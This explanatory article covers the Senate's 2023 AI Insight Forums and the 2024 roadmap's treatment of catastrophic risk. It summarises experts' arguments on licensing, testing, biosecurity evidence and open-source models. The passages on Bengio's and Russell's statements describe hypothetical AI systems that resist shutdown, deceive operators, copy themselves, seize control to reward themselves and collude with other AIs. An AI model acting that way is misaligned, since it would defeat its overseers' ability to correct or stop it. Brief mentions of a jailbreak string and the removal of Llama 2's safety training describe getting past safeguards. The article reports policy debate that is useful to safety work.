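# The May 2024 Senate AI Policy Roadmap and Its Treatment of Catastrophic Risk

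## The Senate working group and its nine closed forums

Four United States senators, calling themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published the Senate AI policy roadmap, a 31-page report titled *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024. They were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer of New York and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, both Democrats, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, both Republicans. The roadmap advises Senate committees on what AI legislation to consider, covering topics such as research funding, copyright, and the possibility that AI could cause mass deaths. It draws on nine private meetings, the AI Insight Forums, which the group held with more than 150 invited experts in the autumn of 2023.

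Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes or enables harm on a very large scale. Existential risk is the part of it that concerns human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Such harm could come from misuse, as when someone uses an AI model to help design a pathogen, or from loss of control, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they can no longer correct it. Alignment is the technical work of making a system's goals match what people want. The concern is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match people across most intellectual tasks. Many experts think these dangers are remote, or that attention to them crowds out harms already under way, such as biased hiring software and fraud. The working group invited both these skeptics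 and people who worry about catastrophic risk.

### How AI risk reached the Senate

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months some of the best-known AI researchers were warning about where the technology was heading. In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Nearly 34,000 people had signed it by December, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record of the forums on the news site Tech Policy Press. That spring, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of the companies building frontier models.

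Several people who signed these appeals later attended Schumer's forums. Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter, came to the first, as did Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who both signed the extinction statement. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who signed both appeals, came to the eighth.

Senators had their own reason to move early, since Congress had failed to pass rules for social media. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he did not want to "let the techies figure it out" again (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). Altman had told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that regulation of AI was essential.

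Schumer set out his plan on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The prepared text, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, has one part on substance and one on process. On substance, Schumer named innovation as the "north star" and put four conditions around it, whose initials spell SAFE:

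- security, for the country against adversaries and rogue groups, and for workers against losing their jobs
- accountability, for uses of AI that exploit people or take their intellectual property
- foundations, meaning democracy and above all elections
- explainability, so that users can learn why a system gave the answer it did

Catastrophic risk is not one of the framework's four headings. Schumer did mention "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether", but the nearest heading, security, deals mostly with hostile states and displaced workers. The subject is more explicit under process, where "guarding against doomsday scenarios" is one of ten subjects planned for the forums, which were meant to fill in the framework.

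### The four senators and the limits of their power

Heinrich and Rounds already co-chaired the Senate's AI Caucus, an informal group of interested members, according to MeriTalk. Young had worked with Schumer on the bill that became the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which paid for American chip factories and research and which Schumer cited as a model for the AI effort. The Republicans, Rounds and Young, did not join to regulate heavily. Young told Jalonick and O'Brien that he took part to make sure Congress acted, but not "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require".

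The working group's senators needed votes from both parties to pass legislation. Democrats and their allies held 51 of the Senate's 100 seats in 2023, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, which must pass the same text before a bill can go to the president.

The four senators could not write law by themselves. When a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the committee with authority over its subject, called the committee of jurisdiction. That committee can hold hearings, amend the bill and vote to send it to the full Senate, or it can take no action, as happens with most bills. By long custom, the majority leader decides which of the surviving bills get time on the Senate floor. As majority leader, Schumer therefore had great power over a finished bill but much less over whether a committee finished one.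 A roadmap is a signed report outside this process, and it binds no committee, agency or company.

In his June speech, Schumer called the committees the "key drivers" of AI policy and named five committee chairs whose help he would need. The working group later wrote that AI fits no single committee's jurisdiction. That was why the group existed, but it also meant that any broad proposal would have to satisfy several chairs. When the last forums ended in December, Rounds said that the group had "five or six" bills in view but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). By May 2024, Schumer said that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" and that different committees would turn the roadmap into separate bills, according to FedScoop's *Schumer says AI roadmap coming soon from Senate working group*.

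An authorising law creates a programme or gives it a legal basis, and often states how much Congress may spend on it, but does not release the money. That requires an appropriation, which Congress normally votes on each year through its appropriations committees. A programme can therefore be authorised but unfunded, or, if an agency starts it under existing powers, funded without a statute of its own to protect it. In the roadmap, the senators asked the Senate to authorise the National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give researchers computing power and data, by passing the CREATE AI Act, and made a separate request for its funding.

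### How a forum worked

Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow for the subject. He said in June that each member in a hearing asks questions for five minutes at a time, on different issues, and that by the time Congress acts, the technology has changed. He wanted experts with opposing views to argue with each other at one table while senators listened.

The working group chose the guests and invited every senator to attend. It planned at least six hours in two sessions for the first forum, on 13 September 2023. Axios (2023) reported the day before that only Schumer and the other three hosts could ask questions in the morning, and that the other senators could not speak. Each guest got three minutes on a topic of their choosing. Company heads who left at midday were asked to have a senior deputy attend the afternoon session.

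Later forums were shorter and looser. The second and seventh ran for three hours, and the fourth ran for two. The hosts took turns leading the questions. For the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, allotted one hour to long-term risks and one to possible solutions, with Young sharing the first hour and Rounds and Heinrich closing. Even if the senators had said nothing, two hours would have given each of the seventeen guests about seven minutes. Some participants in the fourth forum, which was also two hours long and had sixteen guests, told Miller that they felt rushed.

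All nine forums were closed to the press and public. The public record consists of the hosts' opening remarks, the guests' written statements, interviews that guests gave afterwards, and a one-paragraph summary of each forum at the back of the roadmap. Schumer's office posted the statements on its website, and the roadmap's appendix links to those from every forum except the first, which had the most famous guests. The statements are good evidence of what guests asked for, but the record of what they said to each other and how any senator responded is thin and mostly second-hand.

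### Who came

The appendix also lists every participant by forum. It has 174 entries for 169 people, since five appear twice. The table sorts each entry by the first organisation or office it lists. "Business" includes companies, investors, law and consulting firms, and trade associations. Think tanks count as nonprofits, even those housed at a university. People listed with a former post count under that post, and "officials" covers serving and retired public officials and military officers.

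| Date (2023) | Forum | Entries | Business | Nonprofits | Academia | Unions | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Inaugural forum | 31 | 19 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 24 October | Supporting US innovation in AI | 21 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 November | AI and the workforce | 15 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 November | High impact uses of AI | 16 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
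| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| | **Total** | **174** | **77** | **55** | **20** | **16** | **6** |

Business supplied 61 per cent of the entries at the first forum and about 40 per cent after that, for 44 per cent overall. The nonprofit column combines different kinds of groups, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Miller called the national security forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine, counting only two civil society groups and one union alongside many technology and defence people, though the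 table shows less of an imbalance.

Fortune (2023) gave a total of 165 guests, and Miller counted 22 at the first forum, where the appendix lists 31. Both figures are nine lower than the appendix's, and nine organisations at the first forum have a second representative on the list, such as Nick Clegg alongside Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Kent Walker alongside Sundar Pichai for Google. Most likely the appendix includes the afternoon deputies and the press counts leave them out.

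One of the nine forums was on catastrophic risk, and it accounted for 17 of the 174 places. In December the hosts still called the session "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The roadmap renamed it "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", though the summary at the back still refers to preventing doomsday scenarios. Nobody has publicly explained the change, and it may mean little more than that four senators from two parties preferred a less dramatic title.

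Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attended the eighth forum as safety advocates, meaning people who work mainly to reduce catastrophic risk. Most of the other fourteen participants were not safety advocates; they included investors, a robotics executive and critics of AI's present-day harms. Two more safety advocates attended other forums. Max Tegmark, who is president of the Future of Life Institute and helped write the pause letter, was at the second forum, on innovation, along with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had just published a manifesto against slowing AI down. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group on law and long-term risk, was at the sixth, on privacy and liability. In a written statement for that forum, Arnold argued that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for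 what their users post, should not protect the makers of generative AI.

That makes five people out of 169, though the number depends on how the groups are defined. Anthropic and OpenAI both sent staff who work on severe risks, but they are counted here as business. The Center for Humane Technology, which had two people at the first forum, campaigns on AI dangers as well as on social media. The subject also came up outside its own session. Musk and Schmidt both raised existential risk at the first forum, according to a participant who spoke anonymously to Jalonick and O'Brien, and Schumer mentioned doomsday scenarios to reporters as he left.

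More than 60 senators came to the first forum, according to Schumer in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, and Miller put the figure above 65. No later forum came near that number. Apart from the hosts, Miller recorded eleven senators across the two forums of 8 November, five at the seventh forum, and two at the eighth, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, both Democrats. Five came to the national security forum on the same day as the eighth. Miller's lists are incomplete for October, have nothing for 1 November, and leave out staff, who made up more of the room than usual at the eighth forum. The difference of three senators between that day's two forums is too small to show what senators thought about catastrophic risk, but most of those who would have had to vote on a bill about it did not hear the experts discuss it at the eighth forum.

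### The dispute over closed doors

Objections began before the first forum, and the sharpest came from inside the Senate. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He told reporters that it was the largest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age and should have been a real, public hearing, according to *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023). He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had just proposed an alternative, an independent oversight body that would license high-risk AI systems, and had held a public hearing on it the day before the forum.

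Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on Schumer's own leadership team, did attend, but complained afterward. "The people of Massachusetts did not send me here not to ask questions," she told Raw Story. In the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), Warren said that technology billionaires who wanted to lobby for rules that protected their near-monopolies could do it in public. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee and so had more influence than most senators over any AI bill, told reporters that she did not understand why the meeting was closed either, though Michigan Public (2023) reported that she called it helpful and historic.

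Outside groups complained more about who was invited. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, wanted more organisations representing Black, disabled and queer people. More than 70 artists who work with generative AI wrote to Schumer that companies were dominating a conversation about the artists' trade.

Senators who disliked the technology companies took different sides. Bernie Sanders saw nothing wrong with "having a dialogue and listening". Ted Cruz, a Republican who was investigating Meta and Google at the time, found Warren's objection odd, and Blumenthal said he would learn from any source willing to share facts. Young asked the critics to name who was missing from the list. Rounds pointed out that the guests competed with one another and disagreed.

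The hosts argued that the format encouraged candour. They wrote in the roadmap that they wanted "an unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom meet, and that they acted as moderators so that experts could challenge each other. Schumer also used the word "unvarnished" after the first forum. The argument has some force, because participants told Miller that people spoke more freely than they would at a hearing, and witnesses who know that a clip might circulate tend to read out prepared positions. But the privacy was never complete, since a participant anonymously described the first meeting to the Associated Press the same day. Candour among the guests also doesn't answer Warren's other complaint, about senators' silence, because the hosts could have kept the press out and still let the ninety-six other senators ask questions.

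Axios (2023) reported that Schumer told reporters on the day of the first forum that later ones might be open to the public, but none of them were.

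## What experts asked for at the December 2023 forum on catastrophic risk

The eighth Insight Forum, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", began at 10:30 a.m. on 6 December 2023 (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today's Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*). The seventeen guests had one hour to discuss long-term risks and one to discuss solutions. In an opening statement, Schumer told them that the goal was not to cause panic but to consider "what guardrails, if any, should be put in place". Whether to have guardrails at all was an open question, since some guests thought that strict rules for the most advanced models would do more harm than good.

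Schumer then raised the questions he expected them to discuss:

- whether AI could help someone create a deadly new pathogen, or surpass the smartest humans
- the pros and cons of open-sourcing AI models, which means publishing them so that anyone can run and alter them
- the push to build AGI or a superintelligence so powerful that people would see it as a "digital god"
- how advanced AI systems will interact with each other as people supervise them less
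- how many more breakthroughs on the scale of ChatGPT stand between current AI and superintelligence
- whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed the development of AGI

He also asked everyone to stop comparing AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons. Bourgon (2023) recalled in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that guests had to send in written statements of up to five pages beforehand. Those statements contained many comparisons to uranium, nuclear power and electric motors.

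### What guests said about the discussion

The working group published no transcript. The fullest account comes from Miller, who interviewed Malo Bourgon, Stuart Russell, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (a Washington think tank), and Okezue Bell, who led the civil society group Fidutam.

Schumer began by giving each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" for AGI. P(doom) is AI researchers' slang for a personal estimate of the chance that advanced AI ends in catastrophe, and p(hope) presumably means the chance that it goes well. Bourgon put his p(doom) in the double digits, but told Miller that he cared little about the exact figure, since the odds of a coin flip and of Russian roulette were both unacceptable. Russell rejected the question, arguing that people forecast the weather because they can't choose it, whereas what happens with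 AI depends on what people decide. Omaar also declined to give a number, and compared the risk to other unproven ones, such as physicists making a black hole with a particle accelerator.

Russell said that a number of guests answered zero, and they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. He was describing the other side of the debate, and nobody has published a list of the answers. Financial interest can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and OpenAI also had executives at the forum, and the heads of both companies had signed the extinction statement that spring.

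According to Bell, one of the most contentious subjects was whether AGI should be the main doomsday scenario, not whether anyone can build it. Russell was frustrated that many guests denied the risk though none of them claimed to know how to control such a system. Some attendees wanted more time for solutions.

The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists written statements from fifteen guests, and the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later linked to a sixteenth, from Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University. Only Amanda Ballantyne, of the union federation AFL-CIO, has no published statement from that day. The public record does not show which of their written requests the guests repeated aloud, how most of them answered Schumer's opening question, or whether any senator changed their mind.

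### The case for making developers prove safety

Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Bourgon made a similar argument. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and nobody knows how to make sure such a system pursues the goals its makers intend. A capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, because it could not reach that goal if someone changed the system or switched it off.

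Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, described several ways a system might get such a goal. Someone could deliberately tell it to preserve itself above all else, which he thought should be a crime. Developers might also fail to build in the limits they intended. He cited researchers who found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question, including how to build weapons. The goal could also arise from training, in which developers reward a model for good behaviour and penalise it for bad. A sufficiently capable system might come to value the reward for its own sake and take control from its operators so that it could reward itself.

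Bengio argued that, to avoid being switched off, such a system might deceive people, gather resources and copy itself around the world like a computer worm. People could also lose control without any of this, if organisations let AI make more and more decisions because rivals that stopped to check were falling behind. He admitted that nobody can be fully confident about dangers that have not been reproduced in a laboratory, but he considered catastrophe a distinct possibility. Even if people could control AI perfectly, whoever controlled it might use it to dominate others.

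In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) said this usually goes wrong through what he called the King Midas problem, in which a machine pursues exactly the objective people gave it and the objective turns out to be wrong. His example was social media, where simple algorithms told to maximise clicks learned to manipulate users. He thought language models were worse in one respect, because their makers don't know what objectives the models have. The models learn by imitating human writing and may absorb human goals in the process.

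Bourgon (2023) went furthest, writing in *Written statement* that if developers build smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the most likely outcome is human extinction, though present systems pose no such threat. He pointed out that humans have wiped out many species without hating them, because their goals conflicted. His institute had worked on alignment for more than a decade and judged that humanity was nowhere near a solution, which might take generations. The fact that nobody understands these systems is a strong argument for caution but a weaker one for extinction as the most likely outcome, because that prediction depends mostly on the institute's own judgement of how hard alignment is.

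The case for the policies they proposed does not depend on so gloomy a forecast. They all wanted developers to have to prove safety, as the law requires for new medicines.

Bengio asked for the most complete system of regulation. A developer of a potentially dangerous model would have to show that it was safe before fully training it, and again before deploying it. The government could stop either step. Since nobody can be sure of a model's abilities before it exists, he suggested using compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, as a rough guide. Models above a compute threshold would need registration and tight control, and smaller ones would face lighter rules. A regulator would hold a one-way off-switch and decide whether a company could open-source a powerful model. Bengio wanted international agreements, which might block access to the AI supply chain for countries that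 refused to sign. He also wanted several publicly funded nonprofit laboratories spread across democracies, so that if one lost control of an AGI, the others could use theirs for defence.

Russell wanted systems checked at release instead. He acknowledged that "safe" was too vague for a law, and proposed starting with "red lines" that a developer must prove its system will not cross. His examples were a system copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information, and defaming real people. If a system crossed a red line, regulators would take it off the market and might fine the company. He also called for an international coordinating body and joint safety research.

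Russell expected such rules to push companies into the research needed to make AI predictable. But he listed defamation among the mistakes chatbots were already making, so a strict reading of them would probably have removed every major chatbot from sale. A check at release would also come too late to stop a model from copying itself out of the laboratory during training, which is a reason to prefer Bengio's earlier checkpoint.

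Bourgon ideally wanted a new federal office with the power to license frontier development. Until that existed, he suggested that Congress require companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had just announced. The institute could then halt development in a national security emergency. He noted that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five weeks earlier, required companies to report the results of their safety tests but was ambiguous about whether they had to run any, so a company could avoid reporting unfavorable results by not testing. He also proposed that Congress clarify who is liable when AI causes damage, and make rigorous testing part of a developer's duty of care, the legal standard by which courts judge negligence.

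The rest of Bourgon's plan dealt with hardware, on the grounds that advanced chips are hard to get and nobody can train a frontier model without them. He asked for a registry of advanced chips, recording their location, owner and purpose, and more money to stop smuggling. In the long run he wanted an international coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed that it was safe. They would confine frontier chips to a few monitored sites, with no exceptions for any government or military. He admitted that this would take unprecedented global coordination. However, a chip registry and a bigger enforcement budget are the kind of measures Congress ordinarily passes.

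### What the AI companies offered

The two frontier companies at the forum took catastrophic risk seriously in writing and asked Congress for no specific law.

In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan (2023) wrote that the computing power behind the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and that models had become predictably more capable as it grew. He was concerned that models might be hard to steer once they were nearly as intelligent and as aware of their surroundings as their designers, and that even well-behaved systems could disrupt employment and the balance of power between nations. He also noted that almost everyone who has ever said their work might be one of the biggest developments in history was wrong, and that safe AI might turn out to be easy.

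Most of Kaplan's proposal was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September. It sorts models into safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic requires stricter security and stronger evidence of safety for models that could do more harm. If its precautions are inadequate for its models, it has to pause training more powerful ones until it has improved them. Kaplan hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies in a "race to the top", and described such policies as a prototype for possible later regulation.

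OpenAI was still drafting its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework. Aleksander Mądry, who led the team drafting it, said it would track four kinds of catastrophic risk: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI would change how it developed and released its models if results exceeded certain thresholds. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023) contains no request to Congress. Seven months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called regulation essential. Mądry may have said more at the forum, but in writing OpenAI had become much less specific about what it wanted from the law.

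In his statement, Bourgon credited Anthropic for its policy but argued that companies faced a "nigh-insurmountable" financial incentive to keep building more capable models even when the risks were severe. Companies can rewrite their own policies, which they could not do with the licence he was asking for.

### What the biosecurity evidence supported

Unlike most of the other guests, Rocco Casagrande had data. His firm, Gryphon Scientific, had spent much of 2023 testing language models for their developers, to see whether they could help someone cause harm with biology. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (Casagrande, 2023) describes how the firm examined Anthropic's models at the company's request. Staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology wrote several dozen questions about the steps towards a biological weapon and put each one to the models at least ten times, because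 a model may answer differently each time. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time.

Casagrande was more worried by the trend. His team also tested versions simulating models from several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the older versions did significantly worse. He concluded that a study done a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that a year later models might be able to truly help an attacker.

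A correct answer from a language model is little help to an attacker who could have found it in a library. To measure how much a model adds, the research organisation RAND, working with Gryphon, had teams plan an attack on paper, some with a model and some with only the internet. Teams with a model planned the operational side significantly better, but not the science. Casagrande called the result preliminary because there were few teams, and he described the lack of large comparisons as a major shortcoming of the work so far. He called for "concerted action" but did not say what law, if any, he had in mind.

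Alexander Titus, a life scientist at the University of Southern California, looked at similar evidence and urged Congress to slow down. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus*, Titus (2023) said that he regularly asked testing teams how much AI added to what people could already find online, and that to his knowledge nobody had made the comparison. RAND's small study was a start on that question. He wanted the government to establish baselines and consult economists, doctors and ethicists, as well as AI and biosecurity experts, before restricting anything. He argued that overreaction also harms people if fear delays new medicines or better crops. He did support better screening by companies that make DNA to order, which would put the duty on those companies rather than on AI developers.

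Titus and Casagrande agreed that the evidence was incomplete. Waiting for a baseline makes sense if models improve slowly relative to the time needed to run the experiments, but Casagrande's comparison with older models suggested that models were not improving that slowly.

### The case against regulating frontier models

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, complained in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that people who predicted the end of humanity offered little or no data. He considered the proposed regulations more dangerous than the risks they were meant to address. Licensing, he argued, would lead to a form of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves and squeeze out new competitors. He argued that limits on open-source models would also hurt university researchers,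 who can't afford to train large models, and make software less secure, because thousands of outsiders find flaws in open code that a single company would miss.

The security argument works better for ordinary software than for AI. A programmer can read source code, but anyone who looks inside a language model sees trillions of numbers, as Bourgon put it. Casado wrongly wrote that the industry had recently solved this "black box" problem. Kaplan, whose company was trying to reverse-engineer its own models, told the senators the same day that the problem was very difficult and that he hoped for progress on it. Bengio added that researchers had removed the safety training from Meta's open model Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, and that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once copies are on countless machines.

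Russell wanted open-source models to carry code that would let a regulator shut down every copy. He also described the safeguards on open models as trivially easy to remove, and a user who can remove those could presumably remove the shutdown code too. So in practice his rule might have amounted to the ban Casado feared.

Casado's concern about concentrated power was harder to dismiss, and Bengio shared it. Bengio wrote that a single closed system far ahead of all others would be dangerous in itself. He intended his network of public laboratories to avoid that outcome without giving the technology to everybody.

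Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who runs AI Fund, wanted Congress to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone (*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, 2023). An electric motor can go into a blender, a car or an armed drone. Governments regulate the car and the drone, and it would be silly to regulate motors by horsepower instead. Ng thought compute thresholds were the same mistake, since a small model can give bad medical advice or control a weapon as well as a large one can. If the law needed tiers, he suggested basing them on how many people a product reaches.

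This argument depends on a model being like a motor, which does nothing until someone builds it into a product. The behaviour that worried Bengio, such as a system copying itself or deceiving its operators, could begin in the laboratory before any product existed, and a rule about applications would not cover it. Bengio also proposed compute only as a proxy to use before a model exists, and expected regulators to adapt the threshold as the technology changed.

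Ng also tried to put a number on extinction. He broke one scenario into steps, estimated the chance of each over the next hundred years, and multiplied them:

- a leading AI system goes rogue and chooses a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000
- other leading systems fail to spot it and stop it: less than 1 in 100
- it gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100

The product is 1 in 10 million, or about one extinction every billion years. Ng presented this as an illustration with debatable assumptions, but he believed the real risk was vanishingly small.

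Breaking the problem up this way shows where people disagree, which a single p(doom) does not. But the result is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising each figure to 1 in 10 gives 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times higher. Each later figure also has to be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. A system able to choose such a goal and hide it would be unusually good at evading detection, and Bengio suggested that it might form coalitions with the other AI systems that Ng counted on to stop it. The calculation also leaves out the gradual handover of control. Ng's broader complaint was that most arguments for extinction amount to "it could happen", and that he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio signals won't lead aliens to Earth.

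Ng supported some new laws. He asked Congress to fund the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy and other agencies to develop realistic risk scenarios and estimate their likelihood. He also wanted to require companies with very large audiences to open their platforms to scrutiny by agencies, academics and journalists. This requirement would cover some AI developers, but because of the size of their audiences rather than the capabilities of their models.

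Robert Playter, the head of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, shared Ng's dislike of treating AI as one thing. His company's Atlas robot could do a backflip, but he expected that it would need years or decades to learn to tie shoelaces, so progress in one skill is a poor guide to progress in others. Playter (2023), in *Written Statement of Robert Playter*, considered a robot doomsday implausible, but he asked for a ban on mounting weapons on general-purpose robots in civilian life, a stricter measure than most other guests requested.

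Ng wrote that large companies had a reason to exaggerate the danger, because fear could lead to rules that kept out new competitors. Omaar recalled a discussion of whether alarm about AI came from genuine fear or from motives such as regulatory capture. Attendees told Miller that participants quickly dismissed the capture theory, but not everyone can have agreed, since Casado and Ng had both just made that argument in writing.

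Omaar (2023), in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, objected to the way people talked about the subject, arguing that phrases such as "God-like AI" turn a debate about evidence into a story about human arrogance. She compared fears about AI to some people's fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and halting physics research would have been a mistake. The comparison is imperfect because several companies are trying to build AGI, whereas nobody was trying to make a dangerous black hole.

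Omaar still thought Congress should address the risk, since experts disagreed and policymakers had no way to know who was right. She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which would define AGI, develop tests for it, and prepare a plan in case anyone built it. AI companies could volunteer to take part. On a view like Bourgon's, a warning from those tests would come too late, because he expected people to lose control soon after developers became able to build smarter-than-human AI.

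### China and the cost of going slowly

Casado also warned that under strict rules the United States would lose its lead in AI to China, and with it military advantage and influence over how the world uses the technology. This was one answer to Schumer's question about whether other countries would follow American restraint.

Chang and William Hannas, both formerly of the Central Intelligence Agency, replied that nobody knew enough to say. Hannas and Chang (2023) argued in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum* that how fast the United States should move, and at what risk, depends partly on how fast China is moving. They estimated that the United States had fewer than 100 analysts with the language skills to follow Chinese science, compared with some 100,000 people in China who monitor foreign science. They asked for a national centre to track rivals' progress from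 public sources. Such a centre would place no duty on any developer, and its findings could help either side by showing whether there was time for caution.

Bourgon wanted the United States to use its lead and its allies' control over advanced chips to stop countries outside his coalition from training such systems, rather than slow down alone. This would address the worry about competition only if export controls worked, and his request for more money to fight smuggling suggests he knew that some chips were getting past them.

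### Present harms first

Janet Haven, who directed the research institute Data & Society, rejected the premise of the meeting more firmly than Omaar did. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she accepted that a doomsday was possible but called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". She contrasted them with nuclear war, which politicians acted to prevent after they had seen what nuclear weapons do. She wanted Congress to deal first with the harm AI was already causing through biased medical treatment, wrongful decisions about benefits, and abuses in policing.

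On the safety side, Russell replied that he did not want to neglect existing harms, but thought it far better to prepare early and find there was plenty of time than to prepare too late. Bengio similarly argued that society can usually wait for a technology's harms to appear before reacting, but not when the first failure might be irreversible.

Haven was closer to Bengio than to Casado on what the law should do. She asked Congress to mandate testing, evaluation and reporting, and recommended testing AI before deployment. She also wanted an option not to use AI where tests found it unsafe, and pointed out that this would be useful to people worried about existential risk. Her example of testing that had already worked was research into whether AI could help create poisons and bioweapons. She differed from the safety advocates on alignment. A system can be perfectly aligned with the wishes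 of a bad government or a greedy company, so she wanted the public to have a say in what AI is for.

Renée Cummings, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, wrote about the harm that automated decisions do to marginalised people, which she called "data trauma". In *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2023), she asked for audits of algorithms that take this harm into account and involve the communities affected. She did not oppose rules for frontier models, or say whether the audits should be compulsory. Bell saw no need to choose between current problems and long-term safety. He wrote in *AI Insight Forum Statement* that dealing with current problems "will feed into a long-term safety agenda", and he told Miller that discrimination and disinformation might themselves grow into existential risks.

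### The requests side by side

In his closing statement (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*), Schumer listed points he thought everyone could agree on. One was that "we must create and enforce guardrails" for long-term risks as well as for bias and disinformation. Another was that alignment research was key to reducing existential risk, and that the federal government had a role in making sure it happened quickly. Two hours earlier, he had qualified that role with "if any". He told reporters afterwards that the guests had taken a calmer approach than many experts do, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*.

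The written statements support him on research, which people on every side of the argument requested in some form. They support him on enforced guardrails for long-term risk only if "guardrails" is defined loosely enough to include both Bengio's licensing system and Ng's rules for medical devices. The table includes only objections that guests made in writing, and several of these are to part of a request.

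| Request | Who asked for it | Who objected | Would it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing or approval in advance | Bengio (before full training and deployment), Russell (before release), Bourgon | Casado, Ng | Yes |
| Mandatory testing | Bengio, Russell, Bourgon, Haven | Ng, to heavy burdens on the technology itself; Casado, to "overbearing" rules in general | Yes |
| Compute thresholds | Bengio | Ng | Yes, above the threshold |
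| Liability | Bourgon | No direct objection from Casado, Ng or Omaar | Yes, through the courts after harm occurs |
| Incident reporting | Haven in part, who asked for "reporting" without mentioning incidents; Bourgon wanted companies to report test results, not accidents | Ng, to burdensome reporting rules | Yes, if required by law |
| Public safety research | Bengio, Russell, Bourgon; Ng, to estimate the risks; Omaar, to detect AGI | No direct objection from Casado | No |
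| International agreement | Bengio, Russell, Bourgon | Casado indirectly, by warning that restraint would help China | Only once countries wrote it into their own laws |

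## What the roadmap says about catastrophic risk

The working group published the roadmap five months after the eighth forum and recommended none of the binding measures that safety advocates had asked for there. The senators asked committees to study whether several of those measures were needed. These requests appear in a section of just over a page called "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", in a longer section on national security, and in the list of items the senators wanted Congress to fund.

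### The words the senators chose

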